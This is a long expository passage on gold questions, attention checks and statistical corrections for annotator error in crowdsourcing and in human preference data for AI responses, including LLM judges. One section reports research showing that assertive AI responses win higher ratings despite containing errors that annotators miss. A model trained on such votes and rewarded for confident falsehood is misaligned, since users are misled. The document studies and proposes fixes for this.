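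Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) argued that no tremble is large enough to explain why 70% of people choose the worse gamble, since people answering entirely at random would choose it only half the time. Other models let errors depend on how much better one gamble is than the other. Bruner (2008) explains in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance* that in one such model, strong utility, people make fewer errors as the stakes rise. This model could explain many mistakes when the gambles differ by 40 cents, but it still predicts that a majority will choose the better gamble if people value it more.

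Researchers usually assume that a tremble has the same rate on every question. The true-and-error model can give a question its own flip rate, but only if researchers repeat that question.

### When an answer counts as known

A question is useful for measuring lapses only if every attentive person would answer it correctly, which depends on what people notice and believe as well as on the options themselves. Simple arithmetic shows which of Birnbaum's gambles is better, but a researcher who used the combined form as an attention check would exclude most of the people who had read it carefully.

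The back pain question could meet this standard with a few changes. If C and D had the same price, nobody could take a higher price as a sign of quality. If they differed only in the risk of a serious side effect, people could see the difference without weighing or adding anything. The researcher could also ask a few people to explain their choices before the survey begins. Half of the people in Genie and colleagues' trial interviews chose a device with no benefit, which was an early warning that the answer was less obvious than it seemed.

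Researchers can also repeat the control item with the options in swapped positions. A person who lapses on 10% of questions has almost no chance of failing four such tests, and someone who tosses a coin every time fails all four only about 6% of the time. If more than a few people fail every version, they probably understand the question differently from the researcher, who should find out why before counting their answers as errors.

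## Gold questions in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing platforms split large jobs, such as labelling images or checking business listings, among online workers whom the customer never meets. Gold questions show how good each worker's answers are, as long as workers can't tell which questions are gold.

Workers often have to pass a quiz made up entirely of gold questions before they start. The platform then mixes more gold questions into the ordinary work and removes anyone whose score falls below a pass mark. Alternatively, it can keep everyone and give more weight to those who score well. If there are two equally common answers and workers err independently, the best weight for a worker with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)). This is 2.9 for a worker who is right 95% of the time, 0.8 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who tosses a coin. One worker with 95% accuracy therefore outweighs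 three with 70%. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, give reCAPTCHA as a particularly simple case, in which each person answers one question with a known answer and one without.

CrowdFlower, an early platform, let customers mark their own questions as gold, but writing gold by hand is slow, and workers who see the same questions repeatedly learn to recognise them. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues described CrowdFlower's remedy, "programmatic gold", which creates new gold questions by putting deliberate mistakes into items whose answers are known. For example, changing one digit of a shop's correct phone number produces a listing that workers should reject. The customer can choose mistakes that workers often miss, and the platform explains the right answer to anyone who misses one, so the gold also serves as training.

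Gold questions can also come from ordinary work. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that chooses them based on workers' answers and accuracy. The system retires old gold questions and removes any that turn out to be too subjective.

A worker's record helps predict later mistakes, but only moderately well. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, analysed 42,611 ratings of search results by 751 annotators, all of which experts had checked. Their model used each annotator's past errors and experience, the time spent on the rating, and features of the search. It would distinguish a wrong rating from a right one 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the product. Past performance was among the strongest predictors, but features of the task also contributed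 heavily to the predictions, so a single error rate per person omits much of the information that helps predict mistakes.

### Bias and error

A single score also hides what kind of mistakes a worker makes. A confusion matrix lists, for each correct answer, the probability of every answer the worker might give. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, uses the example of web pages that workers rate for advertisers, from G (suitable for everyone) through P and R to X (pornographic). An invented worker who is stricter than the guidelines might have this matrix:

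| Correct rating | Answers G | Answers P | Answers R | Answers X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| P | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| R | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose 70% of pages are G, 15% P, 10% R and 5% X, and the gold questions have the same mix. The strict worker gets only the X pages right and scores 5%. A second worker answers "G" every time without looking and scores 70%. With a pass mark of 60%, the platform would wrongly keep the second worker and reject the strict one.

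Anyone who knows the strict worker's matrix can read "P" as G and "R" as P. An "X" could mean either R or X, but R pages are twice as common as X pages, so reading it as R is right two times in three. After this translation, 95% of the strict worker's labels are correct. The second worker's labels can't be improved, because that worker gives every page the same answer.

*Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) distinguishes these recoverable biases from true errors, which nobody can undo. Its method gives each worker one score for the quality that remains after removing bias. It can do this by turning each answer into probabilities for the correct rating and calculating the expected cost of acting on them. If all mistakes cost the same, the expected cost is 5% for the strict worker and 30% for the one who always answers "G", which is no better than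 having no worker at all. A customer who wants to keep adverts off pornographic pages can set a higher cost for mistakes that would put them there.

A worker's bias can be corrected only if their answers still differ between categories. If the only ratings were "mild" and "severe", a worker who rated everything "severe" would provide no information.

Estimating a full matrix also takes far more gold questions than estimating a single score. In this mix, 20 gold questions contain one X page on average. The platform could add more X pages, but changing the mix of gold questions can shift how workers label, as a later section shows. Telling workers about their mistakes can also make the matrix outdated. If a strict worker becomes less strict, the old matrix will overcorrect the new labels.

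### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate confusion matrices without any gold, based on how workers agree with one another. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cal label the same 100 posts as harmful or harmless. All three agree on 47 posts. Ana disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21 and Cal on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that half the posts are harmful and that each worker errs equally often on both kinds, so one accuracy can stand in for the whole matrix. The algorithm has four steps:

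1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at each post's correct label.
2. Compare each worker with these guesses. Ana matches 89 of them, and Ben and Cal match 79 each.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the labels. If Ana says "harmful" and the others say "harmless", the probability of those answers is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039 if Ana is right, and 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069 if Ben and Cal are. The chance that Ana is right is therefore 0.039/(0.039 + 0.069), or 36%.
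4. Return to step 2, counting each post according to these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when the others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

From the third round on, Ana's answer narrowly beats the other two. If the final accuracies are right, the majority vote labels about 89 posts correctly and the algorithm about 95.

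We can check the final figures by hand. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Ben and Cal agree on 58 posts, as expected if each is right 70% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Ana agrees with each of them on 68 posts, which requires her to be right 95% of the time.

But the same pattern of agreement would appear if Ana were right only 5% of the time and the others 30%, with every label reversed. The algorithm rules this out by starting from the majority vote, on the assumption that most workers are usually right. A few gold questions would test that assumption.

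Gold matters even more when workers share a mistake. Suppose that Ben and Cal misread the guidelines in the same way and give identical answers, which are still right on 70 posts. Because they always agree, the algorithm estimates their accuracy at 100%, and Ana's at 68% because she matches them on 68 posts. The final labels are 70% correct instead of 95%, and having the same three people label more posts would not help. On 20 gold questions, however, Ben and Cal would make about six mistakes each and Ana about one. Gold reveals this shared mistake only if it includes the kind of posts that Ben and Cal mislabel, and if the person who wrote the gold answers didn't misread the guidelines too.

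In practice, majority voting is hard to beat. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that methods based on confusion matrices were, on average, less accurate than majority voting across its datasets. It points out that customers usually collect five or more labels per item, from workers the platform has already selected for quality. That leaves fewer mistakes to correct by weighting the votes better.

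### How many gold questions are enough

A worker who errs on 5% of questions has a 36% chance of answering 20 gold questions without a mistake. For a worker who errs on 15%, the chance is 4%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence of careful work, but most careful workers don't get one. Relaxing the rule lets through many of the less careful workers:

| Rule | Passes with a 5% error rate | Passes with a 15% error rate |
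|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in 20 | 36% | 4% |
| At most 2 mistakes in 20 | 92% | 40% |
| At most 9 mistakes in 100 | 97% | 6% |

If 90% of workers have the lower error rate, careful workers make up 86% of those who fail the first rule and 53% of those who fail the second. A platform that dismisses people after 20 gold questions will therefore lose many careful workers.

A hundred gold questions separate the two groups well, but each one takes the place of a question whose answer the customer wants. Liu and colleagues worked out the best balance for numerical estimates, such as prices. In their simplest model, an answer is the true value plus the worker's personal bias plus random noise. The researcher estimates each worker's bias from k gold questions, subtracts it from that worker's other answers, and averages the results. If every worker answers ℓ questions in total, the expected squared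 error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k)

Adding gold questions shrinks the numerator by measuring the biases better, but it shrinks the denominator by leaving fewer ordinary answers to average. The best number of gold questions is roughly the square root of ℓ. For workers who answer 100 questions each, the best number is 9, and using either 1 or 50 would increase the squared error by about two thirds. If workers also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number rises to about 15.

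Researchers need far less gold if they also learn from how workers agree on the ordinary questions, as Dawid and Skene did. The best number of gold questions is then about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of ordinary questions in the whole project. With 2,500 ordinary questions and as many workers, that is 2 gold questions out of every 100. Liu and colleagues suggest using only enough gold to settle what researchers can't learn from agreement. In one of their datasets, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess too low, which comparing the students with one another would not have shown.

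That advice assumes the model of the workers is right. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers but fitted a model that assumed no bias, the combined method worked best with almost half the questions as gold. Even then, it did worse than scoring workers on gold questions alone.

All these rules minimise the error in the combined answers. Judging by the pass rates above, deciding whether to dismiss one annotator requires more gold questions.

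### Correcting a total instead of each label

Sometimes the customer only wants a proportion, such as the share of an AI system's answers that are correct. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrected the HIV survey described earlier, can adjust this proportion without identifying which labels are wrong. Researchers now use it for AI judges, which replace people in grading other systems' answers.

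With two categories, a confusion matrix has only two free numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity, q₀, is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the share p that the judge accepts is

p = q₁·θ + (1 − q₀)·(1 − θ)

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Solving for θ gives the estimator:

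θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If half of a system's answers are correct, this judge accepts 60% of them, and the formula corrects this to 0.30/0.60, or 50%. If 90% of another system's answers are correct, the judge accepts 84%. Without the correction, the 40-point gap between the two systems would look like 24 points.

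To estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, researchers need a calibration set of answers marked by both people and the judge, which serve as gold questions for the judge. With 200 of them, half correct and half wrong, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of error of about 9 points on a corrected estimate of 50%, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of other answers. Researchers would get a smaller margin, about 7 points, without the judge if people marked 200 randomly chosen answers and the researchers counted the correct ones.

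A judge that recognises correct and wrong answers equally well must be right at least 85% of the time to beat this simple count. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two AI responses, was good enough. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six AI systems, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

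The estimator is especially useful for gold questions because the calibration set needs to match the real task only in its error rates, not in its share of correct answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with calibration sets in which between 30% and 70% of the answers were correct, when the true share was about 51%. The estimator's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points. But the paper's method had intervals about nine times narrower, so it may still be the better choice when the calibration set is representative.

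If the error rates differ between the groups being compared, the correction can make the comparison much less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but an AI judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so a single sensitivity and specificity could not fit both.

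Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was this wide because the formula divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. For Gemma, this denominator was only 0.09, so the formula magnified every error about elevenfold.

Very small calibration sets can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film dataset with only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. Other studies have to assume that error rates carry over to cases they did not calibrate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points.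 Its calibration set contained no pairs in which people wrote both comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the judge's error rates apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

### Questions with more than one right answer

These corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Google's system removes gold questions that are too subjective, which protects workers from losing their jobs over a matter of opinion. But then nobody checks whether workers answer subjective questions carefully.

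In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from genuine disagreement by having annotators judge their own explanations. Annotators read a short text and decided whether a statement about it was true, false or neither. The researchers sampled 500 items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators, either master's students in computational linguistics or members of the research team, gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total.

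At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with the names removed. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as a mistake if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

Annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price. Another answered "false" because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but rejected their own explanation in the second round. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label was a mistake by the researchers' definition, although a majority vote among the other annotators would have kept it.

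Annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations, or 11%. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were mistakes. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement remained, with items still averaging 1.5 labels each.

The researchers then tested whether other methods could find these mistakes. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and the table shows how many of the top 100 were mistakes:

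| Basis for the ranking | Mistakes in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Chance | 15 |
| How readily a small language model learned the label | 24 |
| How few of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label | 35 |
| How few of the four annotators had chosen it | 42 |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 46 |
| How few of the other annotators' judgments accepted the explanations | 47 |

About two thirds of the labels that looked most suspicious because few crowd workers had chosen them were not mistakes by this definition. Nearly all of these were valid labels for items with more than one valid answer. A platform that treats rare answers as errors would mostly delete legitimate minority readings. GPT-4, then a leading model, did almost as well as the other annotators on this measure, but GPT-4 and the annotators could use the explanations, which the vote counts did not include.

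Taking an answer back is imperfect evidence of a mistake. Annotators saw other people's explanations in the second round and may have been swayed by a confident argument. They may also have rejected a clumsily worded explanation while still believing the label. Others may have stood by a misreading, like the people who kept choosing Birnbaum's worse gamble after seeing why it was worse. The 15% also doesn't apply to annotation in general, because the researchers drew their items from a collection of disputed cases.

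The method also takes a lot of annotator time. The four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the labels and explanations and another 15 on the judgments, a combined total of roughly 20 minutes per item. A platform could use the method on a sample of disputed items, but hardly on all of its work.

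## Golden questions for annotators of AI responses

Annotators who compare AI responses mostly answer subjective questions, which make poor golden questions. An expert who would have chosen the other response can't tell whether the annotator was careless or has different tastes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert monitoring works poorly for preference annotation because annotators differ from one another.

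In a related paper by some of the same researchers, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how annotators respond when a bonus depends on gold questions, which they call golden questions. They propose that a reward model should help choose these questions.

### Two kinds of carelessness

The paper offers two models of a careless annotator, which correspond to the lapse rate and the rationality coefficient in the choice formula. One annotator sometimes tosses a coin and otherwise chooses as an attentive person would. The other always takes quality into account, but only weakly, as a skimming reader might. An invented example shows how often each would choose the better response:

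| Annotator | Gold question (value difference of 4) | Ordinary question (value difference of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 98% | 73% |
| Tosses a coin on 20% of questions | 89% | 68% |
| Skims, responding half as strongly to quality | 88% | 62% |

The two careless annotators get almost the same score on gold questions, but skimming does more damage on ordinary ones. The basic correction, which assumes coin tosses, would raise the coin-tosser's 68% to 74%, close to the attentive figure. It would raise the skimmer's 62% only to 66%. A company that wants to correct its data therefore needs to know the kind of carelessness involved, which it can't learn from a score on easy gold questions.

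### When a bonus depends on the check

Suppose a company pays everyone a base wage and adds a bonus for those whose answers to n gold questions imply enough effort. Annotators know the rule and choose how hard to work. For someone whose effort stays fixed above the pass mark, the chance of missing the bonus falls exponentially as n grows. Liu and colleagues prove that it falls much more slowly when annotators can adjust their effort. The reasoning has four steps:

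1. With few gold questions, luck has a large effect on the score, so a sensible annotator works well above the pass mark to be safe.
2. With more questions, the score follows effort more closely. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and part of the safety margin becomes unnecessary.
3. The annotator cuts back until the effort saved by working slightly less is worth no more than the added risk of losing the bonus. The remaining margin is roughly √(log n / n).
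4. Divided by the typical error, this margin is √(log n), which grows very slowly. The chance that bad luck exceeds it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the paper's simplest case. The grade on each gold question equals the annotator's effort plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus is worth about 2.5 times the cost of one unit of effort.

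| Gold questions | Effort above the pass mark | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if effort had stayed at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | less than one in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.4% | practically zero |

The theorem concerns the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which nearly equals the chance of failing when failures are rare. It also shows that, in the worst case, no pass-or-fail bonus can achieve a faster rate and still produce the effort the company wants.

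More gold questions need not lead to worse work, because the company can raise the pass mark to just below the score it expects from the effort it wants. But annotators who put in that effort will still sometimes lose the bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept this. The company could instead pay in proportion to the gold score, so that one unlucky answer never costs the whole bonus. The variance of pay then falls in inverse proportion to the number of gold questions. In the example with 100 questions, proportional pay that gave the same incentive would have about a third of the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail bonus.

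The theory assumes that annotators can't recognise gold questions and save their effort for them. Liu and colleagues therefore require gold questions to look like the others. They also require the answers to be nearly certain.

### Letting a reward model choose the gold

To find such questions, the method runs a reward model on all the pairs that annotators will compare. For each pair, the model's scores give a probability that people will prefer one response to the other. The method selects the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%, and experts can then remove any that look doubtful. The paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because annotators can more easily cheat a system with only a few.

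The researchers checked the idea on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. Agreement was lower over the full set of pairs. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 instead of people, so that part of the check compares one AI system with another.

Agreement of 90% is good for preference data, but it leaves many doubtful answers in a test that decides someone's pay. If the reward model disagreed with 8% of the human labels, an annotator who matched every human label would still miss 4 of 50 gold questions on average. The experts' review is therefore important.

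The two requirements also conflict. The pairs a reward model is most certain about tend to be easy, so they resemble ordinary pairs in format but not in difficulty. The skimmer in the earlier example gets 88% of gold questions right when the value difference is 4, and would get 98% right if it were 8. Choosing pairs with more certain answers makes the answer key more reliable, but it also hides more of the errors that skimming causes on ordinary pairs.

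### The experiment with 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues then compared their gold questions with instructed ones on Prolific. Each of 90 annotators judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half of the annotators, the checks looked like the other questions. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Every annotator received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both checks right.

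The researchers measured quality by how often annotators chose the expected answer on the other seven pairs:

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions separated the two groups better, but their four-point advantage is weak evidence. With 45 people per condition and seven answers per person, the standard error of that advantage would be about five percentage points even if half of each group had passed.

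One of the instructed questions also contradicted the annotators' task, which was to choose the safer response. The prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. Response 1 advised against it and Response 2 explained how, but the added sentence told annotators to "select Response 2 to get the bonus". Someone who compared the responses carefully but missed that sentence would have failed. The Swedish survey check on attentiveness contained a similar contradiction.

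Even a larger difference would not show that gold questions are better at detecting inattention. Gold questions require the same things as the other pairs, including a particular idea of what "safer" means. Someone who reads carefully but has an unusual view of safety may give unexpected answers to both, which increases the difference. An instructed question depends less on such views. The other seven pairs also had relatively clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about quality on difficult comparisons. It also does not test the payment theory, because everyone could earn the same bonus and there were only two checks.

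### Annotators with unusual values

Selecting pairs with near-certain answers partly overcomes the objection that preference questions have no right answer, but it doesn't protect careful annotators who disagree with the majority. Suppose such an annotator sincerely disagrees with the answer key on 15% of gold questions, and the company dismisses anyone who misses more than 10%. The chance of dismissal is 60% with 20 gold questions, 78% with 50 and 90% with 100. Adding questions measures the rate of disagreement more precisely but doesn't show its cause. Asking annotators to briefly explain each unexpected answer would be more informative.

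Whether dismissal is justified depends partly on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls its three models extension, evidence and authority. If annotators simply extend the designers' judgement to more cases, the designers can reasonably test them against their own gold labels. If annotators have authority to decide how the system should behave, the same test lets the designers exclude annotators who disagree with them. Excluding annotators can change the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

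The same tension appears in *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to choose AI responses that satisfy people more reliably, including those who disagree with the majority. Five people with deliberately varied backgrounds rated each response, and the researchers treated their disagreement as information instead of noise. But about 10% of all items were checks. Some were attention checks, such as an instruction to give a particular score or an obviously nonsensical response. Others were gold questions that the researchers had answered themselves.

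The researchers excluded people who failed more than two attention checks, or whose scores on more than 20% of the gold questions differed from the researchers' own by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. They discarded the affected ratings and gave the items to other annotators. They also filtered out people who answered extremely quickly or gave nearly the same score every time. The one-point margin leaves some room for taste, but the remaining disagreement is among people who mostly scored the gold questions within a point of the researchers' scores.

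A fixed limit on the number of failed checks is also harder on annotators who do more work. Suppose an annotator fails 5% of attention checks, and one item in twenty is a check. After 100 items, they have a 0.1% chance of having failed more than two. After 1,000 items, the chance is 46%, although they are no less careful. A limit on the share of failed checks would avoid this, as long as each annotator answers enough checks.

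### Comparing responses from unequal models

Companies can also collect preferences from ordinary users, for instance when ChatGPT shows two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own questions, but they have little reason to choose carefully. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that gold questions don't suit this setting, because the company doesn't control what users ask and can't require them to answer the same question twice.

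Their alternative is to take the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while users who click at random should choose it half the time. If μ is the share of an attentive user's choices that favour the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, the expected share is

½ + η·(μ − ½)

The company can estimate η from a user's history without examining any particular response. Suppose attentive users favour the stronger model 74% of the time, and the company accepts anyone who chose it at least 31 times out of 50. It would wrongly accept about 6% of users who choose at random and reject about 2% of attentive users. If attentive users favoured the stronger model only 60% of the time, even the best cutoff would misclassify about a quarter of each group.

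As with other choice data, the choices alone can't separate μ from attentiveness, because a μ of 0.6 with full attention gives the same 60% as a μ of 1 with an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. These labels provide the outside information that control items normally would.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and random answers replaced some of them. The researchers then trained a language model directly on the choices, with and without the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before training:

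| How often attentive users favour the stronger model | All users | Least attentive removed | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (both responses from the same model) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped only when the models differed in quality, as the theory predicts. But all the attentive users in the simulation had the same preferences, set by one reward model. A real user might prefer the weaker model's responses because they are shorter, and the method would wrongly classify that user as careless. Cai and Li acknowledge that μ can differ between users and suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. Grouping could help if each group's members had similar preferences, but the company would still need to know each group's μ.

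### Errors that careful annotators share

The methods so far detect annotators who differ from everyone else or from the answer key, so they can't find a mistake that most careful people make. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of AI responses, showed how serious this problem can be. Crowd workers judged responses from the language models of the time. As a check, some pairs included a response to a different prompt. Annotators rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

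In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. One group of annotators marked factual errors and other faults, and another rated overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The annotators reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive responses than in cautious ones. Cautious responses contained fewer factual errors than responses written without special instructions, partly because they tended to be shorter, but annotators thought they contained more.

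Assertive responses also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that the tone raised the ratings, since better responses may also sound more confident. The researchers' own error labels were also not strictly unbiased. Still, the comparison reveals a problem that the check with mismatched responses could not, because annotators can recognise a response to the wrong prompt at a glance but may need knowledge or a search to find a false claim in a relevant one.

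Ordinary corrections can make such an error look more like a genuine preference. In an invented case, 80% of attentive annotators choose a confident false answer over a cautious correct one, and 10% of all votes are cast at random. The false answer gets 77% of the votes, which the basic correction raises to 80%. Repeat items don't reveal the mistake if people make it consistently, and methods based on agreement would count against the minority who noticed it, as they did against Ana.

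Choosing gold questions with a reward model could reinforce the problem. A model trained on these votes might score the confident false answer much higher, which would make the pair a candidate for gold. Unless an expert caught the mistake, the company would then withhold bonuses from annotators who had checked the facts.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators, or having several annotators judge each response and aggregating their judgments carefully. Training may help, but adding annotators will not correct a mistake that most of them share. A bonus helps only if it rewards finding such mistakes. In the payment game, annotators do only as much work as the gold questions require, so if all the gold questions are obvious, nobody earns anything by looking up a fact.

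### Planted factual errors

A company could reward fact-checking by planting errors in gold questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels when annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, and this method would apply both. An expert verifies a response, then changes one important fact in a copy while keeping its length and style. The accurate version is better regardless of how annotators vote. CrowdFlower's programmatic gold used the same technique on business listings.

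By also varying the tone, the company could measure how much confident wording misleads people. In an invented test, annotators choose the more accurate of two versions:

| Tone of the accurate version | Tone of the version with the error | Choose the accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the other | Same as the other | 75% |
| Cautious | Confident | 52% |
| Confident | Cautious | 89% |

These shares correspond to value differences of 1.1, 0.1 and 2.1 in the choice formula with no lapses and β set to one. Accuracy therefore contributes 1.1 and confident wording contributes 1.0, so confident wording affects these annotators' judgements almost as much as accuracy does, which gold questions with obvious answers would not reveal.

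If two versions of a response differ only in the planted error, the false one is a dominated option, which hardly anyone has a good reason to prefer. But if they also differ in tone, someone might reasonably prefer a clear answer with a trivial mistake to one full of hedges. The question should therefore ask annotators to judge accuracy in these pairs, not overall quality.

Annotators may also miss an error because they lack knowledge rather than care. A conscientious annotator without medical training may not notice a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist would see at once. Dismissing people for such misses would be unfair, but the misses show which subjects need experts, or annotators with more time and permission to search. If only half of the annotators catch wrong doses, the company should not treat their votes on medical answers as reliable evidence of accuracy.

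Planted errors are a good test of annotators only if they resemble the errors AI systems actually make. A changed date in an otherwise correct paragraph may be easier to find than a plausible argument built on a false premise. The company could reuse mistakes that experts have found in real responses, pairing each with a corrected version. Experts could also check a random sample of ordinary pairs, as Hosking and colleagues did with their 300 examples. This takes more expert time, but it can reveal kinds of error nobody thought to plant.

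## Repeated and reworded items in two preference datasets

A planted error has a right answer, but many comparisons of AI responses turn on taste or values, where an expert has nothing to plant. A researcher can still check whether annotators agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such checks in two existing datasets, because they doubt that every annotation expresses a preference in the first place. They sort answers into four categories:

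| Category | What lies behind the answer | What reveals it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | The same item gets a different answer at another time | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever stands out | The same content in other words gets a different answer | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
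| Measurement artifact | Confusion, carelessness or a different reading of the criteria | Illogical answers to clear-cut items, or groups that read an item differently | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Answers stay the same across times and wordings | Use for training |

Research on decision-making finds that people often form a judgement only when someone asks for it, which is known as a constructed preference. For example, people may choose one option over another but score the rejected option higher when they rate both. Repeating a question in the same words may not reveal that a preference was constructed, because the same words bring the same considerations to mind.

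None of the consistency tests detects differences in how annotators interpret "helpful", or mistakes that people make repeatedly, such as choosing the worse gamble in Birnbaum's work.

### Similar prompts with different scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models about topics they chose and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

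Neither dataset includes planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

These percentages are not error rates. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have given different scores because the responses were different.

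The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. A language model wrote the prompts in sets of eleven. Each set covered one subject and ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and up to two prompts from each set could enter the dataset. Similar prompts could therefore differ in harmfulness by design. Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores for four of the seven pairs. For instance, they expected a question about which personal details a school records to score higher than one about how it records grades. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 differences (44%) went in the direction they expected, so these "inconsistencies" were people noticing a difference that the researchers had noticed too.

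The appendix also gives a much larger count for PRISM, with 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The rate is nearly the same when the threshold admits loosely similar prompts (54.0%) as when prompts must be identical (54.8%). If people were contradicting themselves, identical prompts should have received closer scores. A likelier explanation is that many of these pairs contain different responses to the same prompt. The paper reports that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which fits this larger count much better than the 20%.

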